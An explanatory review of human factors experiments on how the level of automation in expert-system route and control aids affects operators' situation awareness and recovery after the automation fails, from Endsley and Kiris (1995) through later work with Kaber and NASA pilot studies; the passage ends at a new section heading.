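# Expert-System Advice and Full Automation in Navigation Tasks: Effects on Operator Awareness and Recovery from Failure

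## What does it mean to give an expert system more or less say over a navigation decision?

An expert system is a computer program that applies stored rules or knowledge to a problem, such as which of several routes to take, and recommends or makes a decision. Whoever installs one in a cockpit or a car must decide how much say it gets. It can suggest a route and leave the choice to the person, choose a route and wait for the person's agreement, or choose and act alone. This division of a task between person and computer is called the level of automation, and it ranges from fully manual to fully automatic. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), ran an experiment on whether the level of automation affects how well people understand their situation and how quickly they take over when the program fails.

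### Expert systems and the crowded cockpit

The best-known expert systems of the 1980s stored much of their knowledge as if/then rules. Programmers gathered these rules slowly, through long conversations with specialists. According to *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology* (Martin, 1986), a literature review for the US Air Force, this took about 15 person-years for DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating infectious diseases, started from its goal of finding the cause of the infection and worked backwards through its rules, asking for the facts about the patient that they required. A doctor could ask why a question had come up, and the program displayed the reason and the rule behind it. Martin expected pilots to want the same feature before they accepted such a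 program in a cockpit.

Few of these programs had left the laboratory. Of 179 systems in a 1985 catalogue that Martin tabulated, nine were sold commercially and more than 80% were research or demonstration prototypes. Their records were respectable but far from perfect. On 43 difficult cases from a medical journal, the diagnostic program INTERNIST was right 25 times, the doctors treating the patients 28 times, and the specialists who had written up the cases 35 times. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure each machine it sold. In one quarter with more than 3,000 orders, over 85% of the configurations were flawless. Somebody had to make simple corrections to the rest, which is one practical reason for keeping a person involved.

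Cockpit designers wanted expert systems because pilots had too much to read. In *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, January 1984), General Ronald Yates, who managed the F-16 fighter programme, described pilots who received so much information at once that they often did not know what to do first. He wanted something that would point out the targets and the most urgent threat, not more sensors or switches. Two years later, Martin described the same overload and listed navigation among the most likely early uses for expert systems, along with mission planning, fault diagnosis and threat handling.

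The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was then paying for two projects that involved planning a route or a mission. One was a driverless land vehicle whose on-board expert system was to combine a digital terrain map with sensor data, plan the route and issue every steering command. DARPA estimated that this would take about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 rules a second. The other was the Pilot's Associate, a joint effort with the Air Force. Lizza (1991) describes it as a set of cooperating programs: two that assessed the outside world and the aircraft's own systems, two that planned tactics and the mission, and an interface to the pilot. *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987) was subtitled "Enhancing Situational Awareness Through Cooperating Expert Systems", so the hope was that the programs would make pilots more aware of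 what was going on around them.

The Pilot's Associate was meant to help a pilot decide, unlike the land vehicle, which had nobody on board to consult. In *The Application of Human Factors to the Development of Expert Systems*, Endsley (1987) considered how to divide the roles between pilot and program, along with other design questions such as which cockpit systems to automate and how to extract knowledge from pilots. Endsley's criteria for a good design included the pilot's workload, awareness, performance and willingness to accept the program.

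### Five levels and one driver

Endsley's 1987 scheme uses five roles: suggest, concur, veto, decide and act. Sharing them between person and computer in different ways gives five levels.

| Level of automation | The person's roles | The computer's roles |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decide, act | None |
| Decision support | Decide, act | Suggest |
| Consent level | Concur | Decide, act |
| Veto level | Veto | Decide, act |
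| Full automation | None | Decide, act |

For example, a driver might be twelve minutes from a fork where three routes to the same destination split. A traffic display in the car lists each route's distance and current delay.

| Route | Distance from the fork | Time without delay | Delay now | Total now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 km | 20 min | 25 min | 45 min |
| River road | 24 km | 30 min | 5 min | 35 min |
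| Town road | 18 km | 40 min | None | 40 min |

The river road is quickest at the moment, but it is delayed by a queue at a bridge just past the fork, and the wait there is growing by one minute every minute. By the time the driver reaches the fork, the delay will be 17 minutes and the river road will take 47. The times for the other two routes won't change, so the town road, at 40 minutes, is the right choice. The car's expert system can calculate this because it has the rule "if the delay on a route is growing, then add the growth expected before the car arrives."

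The driver steers throughout. Only the choice of route moves between driver and computer, and "acting" means entering the chosen route in a guidance unit that then calls out the turns. Suppose also that the expert system fails six minutes before the fork, before a route has been entered, while the traffic display keeps working.

Under manual control, the driver compares the three routes, chooses one and enters it. Losing the expert system doesn't change the task, because the system had no part in it.

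At the decision-support level, the program compares the routes and suggests the town road. The driver can choose either that or the river road, and then enters the route. If the program stops working, the driver has to compare the routes without help, but is already used to choosing a route and entering it.

Endsley called the consent level "Consensual AI". At this level, the program compares the routes, selects the town road and prompts the driver to approve it. If the driver agrees, the program enters the route. After a failure, the driver must take over comparing the routes, choosing one and entering it, perhaps having looked only at the proposed route until then.

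At the veto level, Endsley's "Monitored AI", the program doesn't need the driver's approval. It chooses the town road and carries out that choice after, say, ten seconds unless the driver stops it. A driver who is watching a lorry in the next lane lets the choice through without considering it. After a failure, the driver has the same work to do as at the consent level, but is less likely to have looked at any route.

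Under full automation, the program compares the routes, chooses one and enters it, and the driver follows the turns. If the program stops working, the driver must notice that no route has come up, then find out which routes exist, how long each one takes and what is happening at the bridge, all within six minutes.

The scheme specifies who has authority over the choice, not how attentive the driver is. A driver with decision support who accepts every suggestion without checking the figures is, in practice, in a position close to full automation, while a conscientious driver under full automation could check every route the program picks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the levels affect what people know.

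### Level and degree

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out an earlier scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, with ten levels for sharing work between an operator on the surface and a partly independent, remote-controlled submarine. They built the levels from smaller steps than Endsley's, such as getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the operator about it. Two computers that both act alone can therefore be at different levels if only one informs the operator afterwards.

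Both scales cover only the choice of route, which is one part of finding one's way. A computer might instead gather traffic reports and leave the choice to the operator. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separated four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation, a broader measure based on this idea, rises with the level of automation and as the computer takes over more stages of the task, from gathering information through to acting.

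In the car, a display that only collects information about delays has a low degree of automation. Adding a projection of the queue at the bridge raises it, suggesting a route raises it again, and entering the route automatically raises it further. Some pairs of systems have no clear order. For example, one car might have fully automatic traffic analysis but no route advice, while another has patchy analysis and tentatively suggests a route. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give analysis relative to advice.

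The distinction also shows that the steps on Endsley's scale are unequal. In the single step from decision support to the consent level, the computer takes on two roles, deciding and acting. From there up to full automation, its roles stay the same and only the person's power to intervene shrinks.

### What the driver knows, and how to find out

Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels, which are separate from the levels of automation. Level 1 is perceiving what matters, such as when the driver sees that the river road has a five-minute delay and that the queue is growing. Level 2 is understanding what this means, which here is that the river road is currently the quickest route, five minutes faster than the town road. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, which here is that the river road will be the slowest of the three routes by the time the car reaches the fork.

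Each level depends on the one before it, and a driver can stop at any of them. A driver who reached the first two levels but not the third would look at the town road on the screen, see 40 minutes against 35, and conclude that the expert system had made a mistake.

Drivers asked after the trip what they had known would give poor answers, because people forget, reconstruct the past to fit how things turned out, and overgeneralise. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids this by questioning people during the task. The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the display and asks about the situation at that moment. The freezes come at random times, so people cannot prepare for them (*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*).

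If the simulation froze right at the start of the twelve minutes, the driver might be asked how long the delay on the motorway is (25 minutes; level 1), which route is quickest now (the river road; level 2), and which route will be quickest when they reach the fork (the town road; level 3). The simulator's record supplies the correct answers, so the score does not depend on how well informed the driver feels. SAGAT measures what the driver knows without looking at the screen, so a driver who has memorised nothing but knows exactly where to look will score badly and might still cope.

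Awareness has to be measured separately from performance because, while the expert system works, a driver using full automation can arrive by the best route and still know nothing about the other roads. The meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance across 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. This association is enough to make awareness worth protecting, but a high SAGAT score does not guarantee a good recovery, meaning fast and accurate manual work after the automation fails.

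### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have not been controlling a task have difficulty noticing when the automation fails and taking over. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, split the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in. Under full automation, the driver has to do both, in that order.

Cases in aviation made designers worry about automation. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the near-loss of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine, which hid the problem from the crew. When the autopilot's control ended, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off, killing all but one of the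 people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed, and the warning system they relied on to catch that error did not sound. Crews can therefore come to depend even on automation that only monitors and makes no decisions.

Kaber and Endsley list four consequences of being out of the loop: people overlook changes they ought to catch, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the situation, and lose manual skill. Lapses of attention and awareness can appear within a single session, but manual skills probably decay over months or years, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can hardly show that decay.

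They partly blame the way engineers divided the work. Engineers usually automated whatever the technology could handle, often to save on staff, and left the operator with the leftover tasks and the duty of monitoring, which people do badly. Endsley and Kaber (1999) observe in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that designers had also tended to assign each task entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. The alternative was an intermediate level of automation. The argument is that a person who keeps a real part in the decision continues to attend to the information behind it, and so understands more when the computer fails and recovers sooner. This predicts that a driver will answer SAGAT questions better with decision support than under full automation, and will choose a route faster once the program has stopped.

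The prediction is better justified for decision support than for the consent and veto levels. Kaber and Endsley themselves count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, because the person observes and responds instead of planning and choosing as a manual operator would. A driver who only has to approve the town road might learn little more about the bridge than one who isn't asked.

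## What did the 1995 route-choice experiment do, and what did it find?

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether people cope better with an expert system's failure if they had taken part in its decisions. Participants chose routes in a simulated navigation task with an expert system whose role varied across the five levels. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Endsley and Kiris compared participants' decision times after the failure and their understanding of the situation, and also measured mental workload.

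Once the expert system failed, people who had worked with it decided more slowly than people who had made such decisions manually all along. Full automation led to the longest delays and the poorest understanding. Endsley and Kiris reported that low awareness corresponded with slow decisions, and they called the person's level of control "a major factor in moderating this loss" of awareness.

Endsley and Kiris give no figures in their abstract. They do not state there how many people took part, how they assigned people to levels, what each route problem displayed, how the program presented its advice, or how many problems came before the failure. The abstract also omits the workload results and the length of the delay in seconds. The length matters in practice because a driver six minutes from a fork could lose five seconds and still have time to compare three routes, but losing four minutes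 would leave little time to do so.

The reported harm is slower decisions, but recovery also depends on choosing well. Suppose that after the failure one driver takes 90 seconds, reads the traffic display and picks the town road. Another takes 20 seconds and picks the river road because it was the quickest route when they last looked. If the town road is now quicker, the second driver decided sooner but recovered worse. Slow decisions could therefore partly reflect sensible caution, with people working out what has changed before they choose. Decision times alone cannot distinguish that from confusion, and the abstract contains no results on the quality of the choices.

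### "Preserved" or "lost less"?

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) cite the 1995 experiment among the studies that found benefits of a medium degree of automation for "maintaining situation awareness and skills". They explain that such designs are based on the assumption that a medium degree captures the benefits of automation while preventing the loss of awareness and manual skill.

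"Maintaining" is too strong a word for the 1995 result. Kaber, Onal and Endsley reported in a 2000 paper that understanding was lower under both semi-automated conditions and full automation than under manual control. Endsley wrote in a 1999 chapter that the loss was greater under full automation than under partial automation. These statements are consistent because the first compares automation with manual control, while the second compares full with partial automation. Suppose people scored 80 out of 100 for understanding under manual control, 65 at the intermediate levels and 50 under full automation (invented numbers). Partial automation would halve the loss, but scores would still be 15 points lower than under manual control. The original wording also implies that some loss occurred, since a factor can only moderate a loss that occurs.

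The evidence for the claim about skills is even weaker, because manual skill probably decays too slowly to show up in a short experiment. People may have decided faster after using decision support just because they had been choosing routes a few minutes earlier.

Drivers lost less awareness with expert-system advice than with full automation, but they still lost some, so the implications for a designer depend on the existing system. A designer with a fully automatic route planner can take the experiment as a reason to hand part of the decision back to the driver. A designer considering adding an expert system to a manual task should expect drivers to understand less, even if the program only makes suggestions, and should weigh that against the value of the advice.

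Suppose an expert system saves five minutes on each trip when it works. When it fails, the trip takes ten minutes longer than it would without the system if the driver is using decision support, and twenty minutes longer under full automation. Decision support then saves time overall if it fails on fewer than one trip in three, and full automation does if it fails on fewer than one in five. If failures are rare, both save time, and the argument for keeping the driver involved has to rest on failures with consequences worse than delay.

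### Which intermediate level?

"Semi-automated" covers decision support, the consent level and the veto level, and an average over all three could hide most of what a designer wants to know. In the invented example, an average of 65 could come from a score of 65 at every level, or from 75 with decision support and 60 at each of the other two. In the first case, the understanding scores would give a designer no reason to prefer one intermediate level to another, but in the second they would be a good reason to stop at decision support.

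Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, which is a reason to expect something like the second pattern. The consent level closely fits that description, while the veto level is closer to their account of monitoring, in which the operator watches for a sign that something needs correcting and otherwise does nothing.

Some evidence does not fit this neat ordering. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) in which people dealt with faults in a simulated process-control task. One automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. Another also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. When the aid failed completely, people who had used the second aid did better by hand than those who had used the first. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, perhaps because it would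 act if they did nothing.

Manzey and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. The veto version gave people a fixed interval to object, so the groups worked under different time pressure, and there were strong practice effects. Still, the result is a plausible reason not to infer how closely people pay attention from the level of automation alone. A driver who has ten seconds to stop a bad choice might examine it more carefully than one who can take their time to accept or ignore a suggestion.

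### What the design can establish

In the 1995 experiment, the experimenters set the level of automation. On real roads, the drivers who let a program choose the route may be the ones who know the area least or care least about how they get there. If they were lost after a failure, it would be hard to tell whether automation was the cause. Assigning the level of automation removes that difficulty, provided that the people and the problems at each level are otherwise comparable. The finding that full automation led to slower decisions than partial automation is therefore better evidence of an effect of automation than any comparison of drivers who chose their own settings.

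The failure was obvious, so people knew they had to take over. The delay therefore can't simply be the time they needed to notice that the program had stopped. The experiment is mostly about what happens after people notice a failure. A navigation program that goes wrong without an obvious sign could cause a longer delay, since the driver would first have to discover the failure.

When a failure is evident, drivers also have no chance to follow bad advice. Manzey and colleagues point out that the early studies of how the degree of automation affects performance, including this one, did not address uncritical reliance on an automated aid. Because the two kinds of failure make different demands on drivers, recovering quickly when an expert system stops does not guarantee that they will resist its advice when it confidently recommends the wrong road.

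Short exposure could bias the result in either direction. Kaber and Endsley associate complacency with highly reliable automation, which operators come to trust heavily. A brief experiment leaves little time for that, so people who have used a dependable system for months might do worse when it fails than the participants did. But experience of failures can also make people more careful. In earlier work that Manzey and colleagues review, people who had never seen an aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In their own second experiment, failures had stronger effects than a run of reliable operation. The harm from a first failure may therefore overstate the harm from later ones.

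The simulation is another limitation. It lets experimenters cause a failure on purpose and ask people what they know at a chosen moment, which would be difficult and perhaps dangerous in traffic. But participants who choose badly don't miss a flight or get stuck in a queue at a bridge. Real consequences might make drivers follow the route more closely while the program works, but might also make taking over more stressful. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

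The evidence is weakest on whether low awareness caused the slow decisions. Endsley and Kiris found that the two occurred together, as would be expected if poor understanding slows people down. But full automation also takes away practice. By the time the failure comes, someone in the manual condition has just made several similar choices, while someone under full automation has made none. Even a driver who knew every delay on every road might then be slow because they had not compared routes or entered one before.

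Comparing the averages for the five levels cannot separate these explanations, because practice and awareness may both decline as the computer takes over more of the task. Comparing people who had worked at the same level would be more informative. If awareness matters in its own right, then among drivers under full automation, those who happened to know about the growing queue at the bridge should choose a route sooner than those who did not. However, a driver who is quick at comparing routes may also be good at keeping track of them. An experimenter could avoid this problem by briefing a randomly chosen half of the drivers on the traffic at the moment of failure. If the briefing removed most of the delay, missing knowledge would be the likely cause, but if the briefed drivers were still slow, lack of practice would seem the better explanation.

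## Did the finding hold when the same researchers tested other control tasks?

The finding held only in part when Endsley and David Kaber, an industrial engineer, replaced the route-choosing task with a faster one in which people cleared moving targets from a screen. People who carried out the actions themselves recovered better when the automation stopped, which fits the 1995 result fairly well. But people understood the situation best when the computer made or shared in the choice, including under full automation, where understanding had been lowest in 1995.

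### Ten levels instead of five

The 1995 scale can't show which part of the work keeps people in the loop, because the computer takes over deciding and acting in a single step. Endsley and Kaber therefore built a scale that assigns each part separately. Kaber and Endsley distinguish four functions: monitoring (scanning the displays to see what is happening), generating (working out possible strategies), selecting (choosing one) and implementing (carrying it out). The person, the computer or both can perform each function.

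| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
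| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A higher number doesn't always mean the person does less. Shared Control ranks above Batch Processing because the computer helps generate strategies, but it also returns some of the implementation to the person. Rigid System and Automated Decision Making have no obvious order either. Under Rigid System, the person selects from a list the computer made alone, while under Automated Decision Making, the person helps make the list and the computer selects. Supervisory Control and Full Automation differ only in whether the person still shares the monitoring.

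The level names can also mislead anyone comparing this scale with the 1995 one. At the new Decision Support level, the computer carries out the person's choice, whereas in 1995 the person carried it out. The old decision support level is closest to Shared Control, although the computer does some of the acting at that level. The old consent level roughly matches Blended Decision Making, where the person has some say in the selection and the computer then acts. Any comparison between the two experiments is therefore approximate.

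### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

Endsley and Kaber published the experiment twice, briefly in 1997 and at length in 1999. Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials of a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of the display at different speeds. Students earned a reward only for eliminating a box completely, and were penalised if it reached the centre. Nobody could clear every box, so students needed a strategy for choosing which to lose.

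The task looks like a simple video game, but Kaber and Endsley wanted it to share features with air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and the remote operation of machines. In all of these, people pursue several goals at once and have little time for the tasks competing for their attention.

Here is an invented example in which losing any box costs the same penalty.

| Box | Time until it reaches the centre | Time needed to clear it | Reward |
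|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 9 s | 3 s | 4 points |
| Red | 12 s | 8 s | 10 points |
| Green | 14 s | 5 s | 6 points |

Clearing all three boxes would take 16 seconds, and the last one arrives after 14 seconds, so the student has to skip one. A student who starts with the nearest box, the blue one, has time for only one of the others and earns at most 14 points. Clearing red and then green takes 13 seconds and earns 16 points.

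Generating here means finding the orders that would work, selecting means choosing red then green, and implementing means clearing the two boxes. With Action Support, the student plans the order and the computer helps clear the boxes. With Batch Processing, the student puts red and green in a queue and the computer clears them, so the student can plan for what comes next. Under Supervisory Control, the computer finds the orders, picks one and clears the boxes while the student watches.

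Two of the four trials tested recovery. The automation stopped three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. The other two trials tested situation awareness with SAGAT, using three freezes.

Thirty students each had two recovery trials, which gives 60 trials, or about six for each of the ten levels if Endsley and Kaber spread them evenly. The same applies to the awareness data. Samples this small can show large differences between levels but will often miss moderate ones, so there may be a difference even where Kaber and Endsley found no significant one.

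The students also lost the automation three times in ten minutes, which gave them little chance to become complacent.

### The best level depended on the measure

While the automation worked, help with implementing improved performance the most. With Action Support and Batch Processing, students dealt with far more boxes than under Manual Control, and more than at levels where the computer helped with generating or selecting. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that performance was worse when person and computer generated strategies together than when either did so alone, perhaps because the student had to read the computer's suggestions as well as think of some.

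The levels of automation rank differently by how many boxes students lost. Students let the most boxes reach the centre under Manual Control and the fewest under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making. A designer who wants high output would therefore choose a lower level of automation than one who mainly wants to avoid missing anything.

Performance depended little on whether the person or the computer did the selecting. Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference between Blended Decision Making, where the two selected jointly, and the neighbouring levels where one of them selected alone. Rigid System, where a person selected, also did not differ significantly from Supervisory Control, where a computer selected. These results fit poorly with the idea behind the 1995 experiment, which centred on the person's say in the decision.

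When the automation stopped, students who had helped implement actions recovered better. Recovery was worst after Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, in which students had lined up targets in advance. These students took longer to regain control and then cleared fewer boxes by hand. The two measures overlap because the manual period lasted only a minute. A student who clears a box every five seconds can clear twelve in a minute, but only nine after taking 15 seconds to start.

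Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students planning ahead and overlooking what was happening at that moment, including the computer's failure. In the example, a student who has queued red and green is already thinking about the next boxes. When the computer stops, the red box is still moving towards the centre, but the student regards it as dealt with. Similarly, a driver who had programmed the next six turns might be thinking about the sixth when the guidance unit failed before the second.

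If that is right, the delay includes the time students needed to notice the failure. In the 1995 experiment the failure was obvious, so the two experiments may have measured somewhat different delays.

The 1999 abstract describes the result more broadly, stating that removing people from implementing harms their recovery. Under full automation people implement nothing, so this account predicts poor recovery. But they also have nothing to queue, so if thinking ahead causes the harm, as the queuing account suggests, they might recover better than people using Batch Processing. Kaber and Endsley identify the third and eighth of their ten levels as the harmful ones, which favours the queuing account. It also means that recovery did not simply get worse as the computer took over more of the work.

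As in the 1995 study, practice could explain part of the benefit. After a failure, a student who has been filling a queue has to switch to a different job, while one who has been clearing boxes keeps doing much the same thing.

### Was choosing too much work?

Surprisingly, the only aspect of awareness that differed significantly between levels of automation was how well students understood the situation, meaning which boxes had priority and how far the work on them had got. What they perceived and predicted did not differ significantly. Understanding was best with Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation, the four levels at which the student did not have to select alone. It was worse at all the other levels, including Manual Control.

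That is close to the reverse of the 1995 result. It calls for some caution, because Kaber and Endsley tested three kinds of question and only one gave a significant result. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

Kaber and Endsley attribute the result to overload. Students who had to monitor the display, generate strategies and select one may have had too little time left to take in the boxes. Letting the computer select the strategy gave them that time. Students also reported less workload when the computer did the selecting, which supports this explanation.

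Overload does not explain the Rigid System results well. At that level, the computer generates all the strategies and clears the boxes, and the student only picks from a list. Yet understanding was no better than at the other levels where students selected alone. Under Automated Decision Making, students had to help generate strategies and still understood well. If overload was the cause, selecting a strategy must have been a heavy burden even for students with little else to do.

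Other explanations are possible. A student who is choosing a target may focus on two or three boxes and miss the rest, however much time there is. Or students may have seen which boxes had priority by watching the computer clear red, then green, and ignore blue, without having to work it out. In that case, a high score would show that the student had followed the computer's plan, but not that the student could have made a good one.

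Endsley and Kaber could have tested the overload explanation by slowing the boxes down. With enough time, students who did their own selecting should have understood as much as the others. If they still understood less, the cause would have to be something other than overload.

Overload could also explain why this result differs from the 1995 one. Automation frees people's attention but takes away their reason to look. The extra time may matter more in a hectic task, while in a slower one, where people could keep up anyway, they may stop looking. If the 1995 route problems left people time to spare, full automation would have reduced their understanding there and improved it in the task with the boxes. This explanation is plausible, but Endsley and Kaber did not test it by varying the pace.

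Better awareness also did not always come with better recovery. Students using Automated Decision Making were among the best at understanding the boxes and among the worst at recovering. Students using Action Support understood less, but helping to carry out the actions made it easier for them to recover. One possible reason is that SAGAT measured awareness of the boxes, while a student in a failure first has to realise that the computer has stopped. Knowing that the red box matters most doesn't help much if the student thinks the computer is still clearing it.

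Endsley and Kaber measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not check whether students who knew more at the moment of failure recovered faster.

Kaber and Endsley nevertheless recommend intermediate levels of automation, partly because they say these protect operators from losing awareness. Their data only partly support this, since the levels at which operators had the best understanding were all in the upper half of the scale and included Full Automation. The recovery results give a stronger reason to keep people involved in implementation.

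### Giving people a second job

Full automation may have done well in this experiment because the students had nothing else to look at. In a car or a control room, people who are no longer needed for one task usually turn to another. Kaber added a second task in a 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people performed a dynamic control simulation while monitoring a gauge.

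Kaber tested five levels from the scale: Batch Processing, Shared Control, Blended Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation. He also varied the share of time the automation was on (0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100%), with the person working by hand the rest of the time. Switching control back and forth between person and computer like this is called adaptive automation.

The level of automation largely determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of it, while the share of time under automation largely determined how much workload they felt and how well they monitored the gauge. People monitored the gauge better when the computer worked for more of the time, presumably because they had more attention to spare.

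Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, grouped the levels of automation into low, intermediate and high. People performed best with low-level automation, but their awareness was higher at intermediate levels. The greater awareness did not come with better performance or a lighter workload.

This result is closer to the 1995 finding than the result of the box experiment was, because awareness was highest at the middle levels of automation. Kaber found that the share of time the automation was on had little effect on awareness, even though people watched the gauge more closely when that share was larger. So the lower awareness under full automation probably isn't due only to people turning their spare attention to the gauge and losing track of the main task. What people did while the automation was on seems to have mattered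 more than how long it was on.

In the dissertation, Batch Processing gave the best overall performance of the five levels of automation, and keeping automation on all the time gave the best results of the five schedules. But Batch Processing did not do best when it was on all the time. Designers therefore can't assume that the best level and the best schedule from separate comparisons will work best together.

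In the earlier experiment, Batch Processing was one of the two levels of automation with the worst recovery from failure. A designer who judged it only by how much work people got done would still have good reason to install it. The 2004 results cannot show whether it also hurt recovery, because people returned to manual work on a schedule and not after a failure.

In Kaber and Endsley's 2004 study, awareness improved at intermediate levels of automation, but performance was best at a low level. They concluded that intermediate levels and adaptive automation had different merits. For intermediate levels the merit was awareness, which would be useful mainly if it helped people cope when something went wrong. Later writers have sometimes overstated these results. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the study as evidence that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance and supported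 awareness, compared with fully manual or fully automatic control.

### How far the follow-ups support the 1995 result

The box experiment suggests another way to interpret the 1995 experiment. When Endsley and Kaber separated choosing an action from carrying it out, operators recovered better if they helped carry it out. Leaving the choice to the computer did little harm to performance and was associated with better understanding. Some of the advantage of decision support in a navigation task may therefore come from having the driver enter the route. A designer could easily test this by letting the program choose the route and having the driver enter it.

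A task with boxes on a screen is very different from work in a cockpit or a power station, however. In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested five levels of automation on a somewhat more realistic task, using a simulated robot that handled nuclear materials. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied automation in realistic process-control simulators for twenty years, doubt that scales of automation levels are of much use to designers. In their experience, human factors models have shown "little utility in predicting performance outcomes" on complex tasks of that kind. They were replying to a later paper by Kaber, and agreed with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence for predictions based on levels of automation.

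Their criticism applies to any attempt to derive a general rule from the ten-level scale. The best level for awareness differed even between Endsley and Kaber's own experiments.

| Experiment | Best awareness | Best recovery | Same level for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route choice (1995) | Manual control, with full automation worst | Manual control, with full automation slowest | Yes |
| Moving boxes (1997 and 1999) | Levels where the computer selected or shared the selection, including full automation | Levels where the person took part in implementing | No |
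| Control task with a gauge (1996 and 2004) | Intermediate levels | Not tested; low-level automation gave the best performance | No comparison possible |

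## Did it hold for pilots, ship operators and people supervising vehicles?

Other researchers tested flight paths, walking routes and ships instead of boxes on a screen, and mostly confirmed the 1995 finding about awareness. People knew less about what was happening, or took longer to find out, when a computer chose the path or did the steering. These experiments provide much less evidence about recovery because the automation almost never failed.

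### Pilots routing around other aircraft

The closest match to the 1995 experiment is *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (2009), by Dao, Brandt and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and California State University Long Beach. They asked commercial airline pilots to resolve conflicts, situations where their aircraft would pass too close to another one unless somebody changed its flight plan. Seventeen pilots took part, but the analysis left out five who had trouble learning the display and the tools.

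Every pilot worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, the pilot stretched and bent the flight plan on the screen until it was free of conflicts. In the interactive condition, which corresponds to decision support, a program proposed a new path that the pilot could accept or change. In the automated condition, the pilot examined the program's path and then had to execute it unchanged. This is close to full automation, except that the pilot still gave the final command. Even in the manual condition, software detected the conflicts and checked the paths that pilots drew.

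Each trial lasted about three minutes, including 90 seconds for the pilot to choose a path. The pilot then answered three questions about past, present or future traffic. Dao and colleagues left the display on during the questions and timed the answers, whereas SAGAT would have hidden it. They reasoned that a pilot who knows the answer, or knows where to look for it, will reply sooner than one who has to search. The score therefore depends less on memory than a SAGAT score does.

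| Condition | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 72% | 18.2 s |
| Interactive | 69% | 19.6 s |
| Automated | 73% | 27.2 s |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the differences in time were. Dao and colleagues concluded that pilots had better awareness when they made the path themselves or could modify it. A narrower interpretation is that pilots could find the same information in all three conditions, but took eight or nine seconds longer after executing a path they had no say in. That delay hardly matters if the next conflict is ten minutes away, but could matter a great deal if the pilot has 20 seconds to act. However, the delay was in answering questions, which is not the same task as flying the aircraft.

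Pilots who received suggestions were only 1.4 seconds slower than pilots working manually, a difference that was not significant. Endsley's later accounts of the 1995 experiment describe some loss of understanding even with partial automation. Twelve pilots are too few to rule out a small loss of that kind, but it must have been much smaller than the loss in the automated condition.

Dao and colleagues had instead expected manual work to overload the pilots and leave them less aware than pilots with help, which is roughly what happened in the box experiment. But the pilots had 90 seconds for a single conflict, while the students had several boxes closing in at once. The contrasting results fit the idea that automation helps awareness in a hectic task and harms it in a slower one, but they are not strong evidence for it because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

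The main weakness is that every pilot did the automated trials first, so the slow answers might only reflect unfamiliarity. Dao and colleagues compared the two halves of the automated block and found no improvement (26.1 seconds, then 26.8), but this is only partly reassuring. Between the automated block and the others, the pilots trained on the path-drawing tool, which may have taught them where to find things on the display. Comparing halves of the first block could not reveal a gain from that later training.

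Dao and colleagues included no failures in the experiment. They told the pilots that conflict detection was 100% reliable, and no pilot had to take over from a program that had stopped.

### Planning a walk on the Moon

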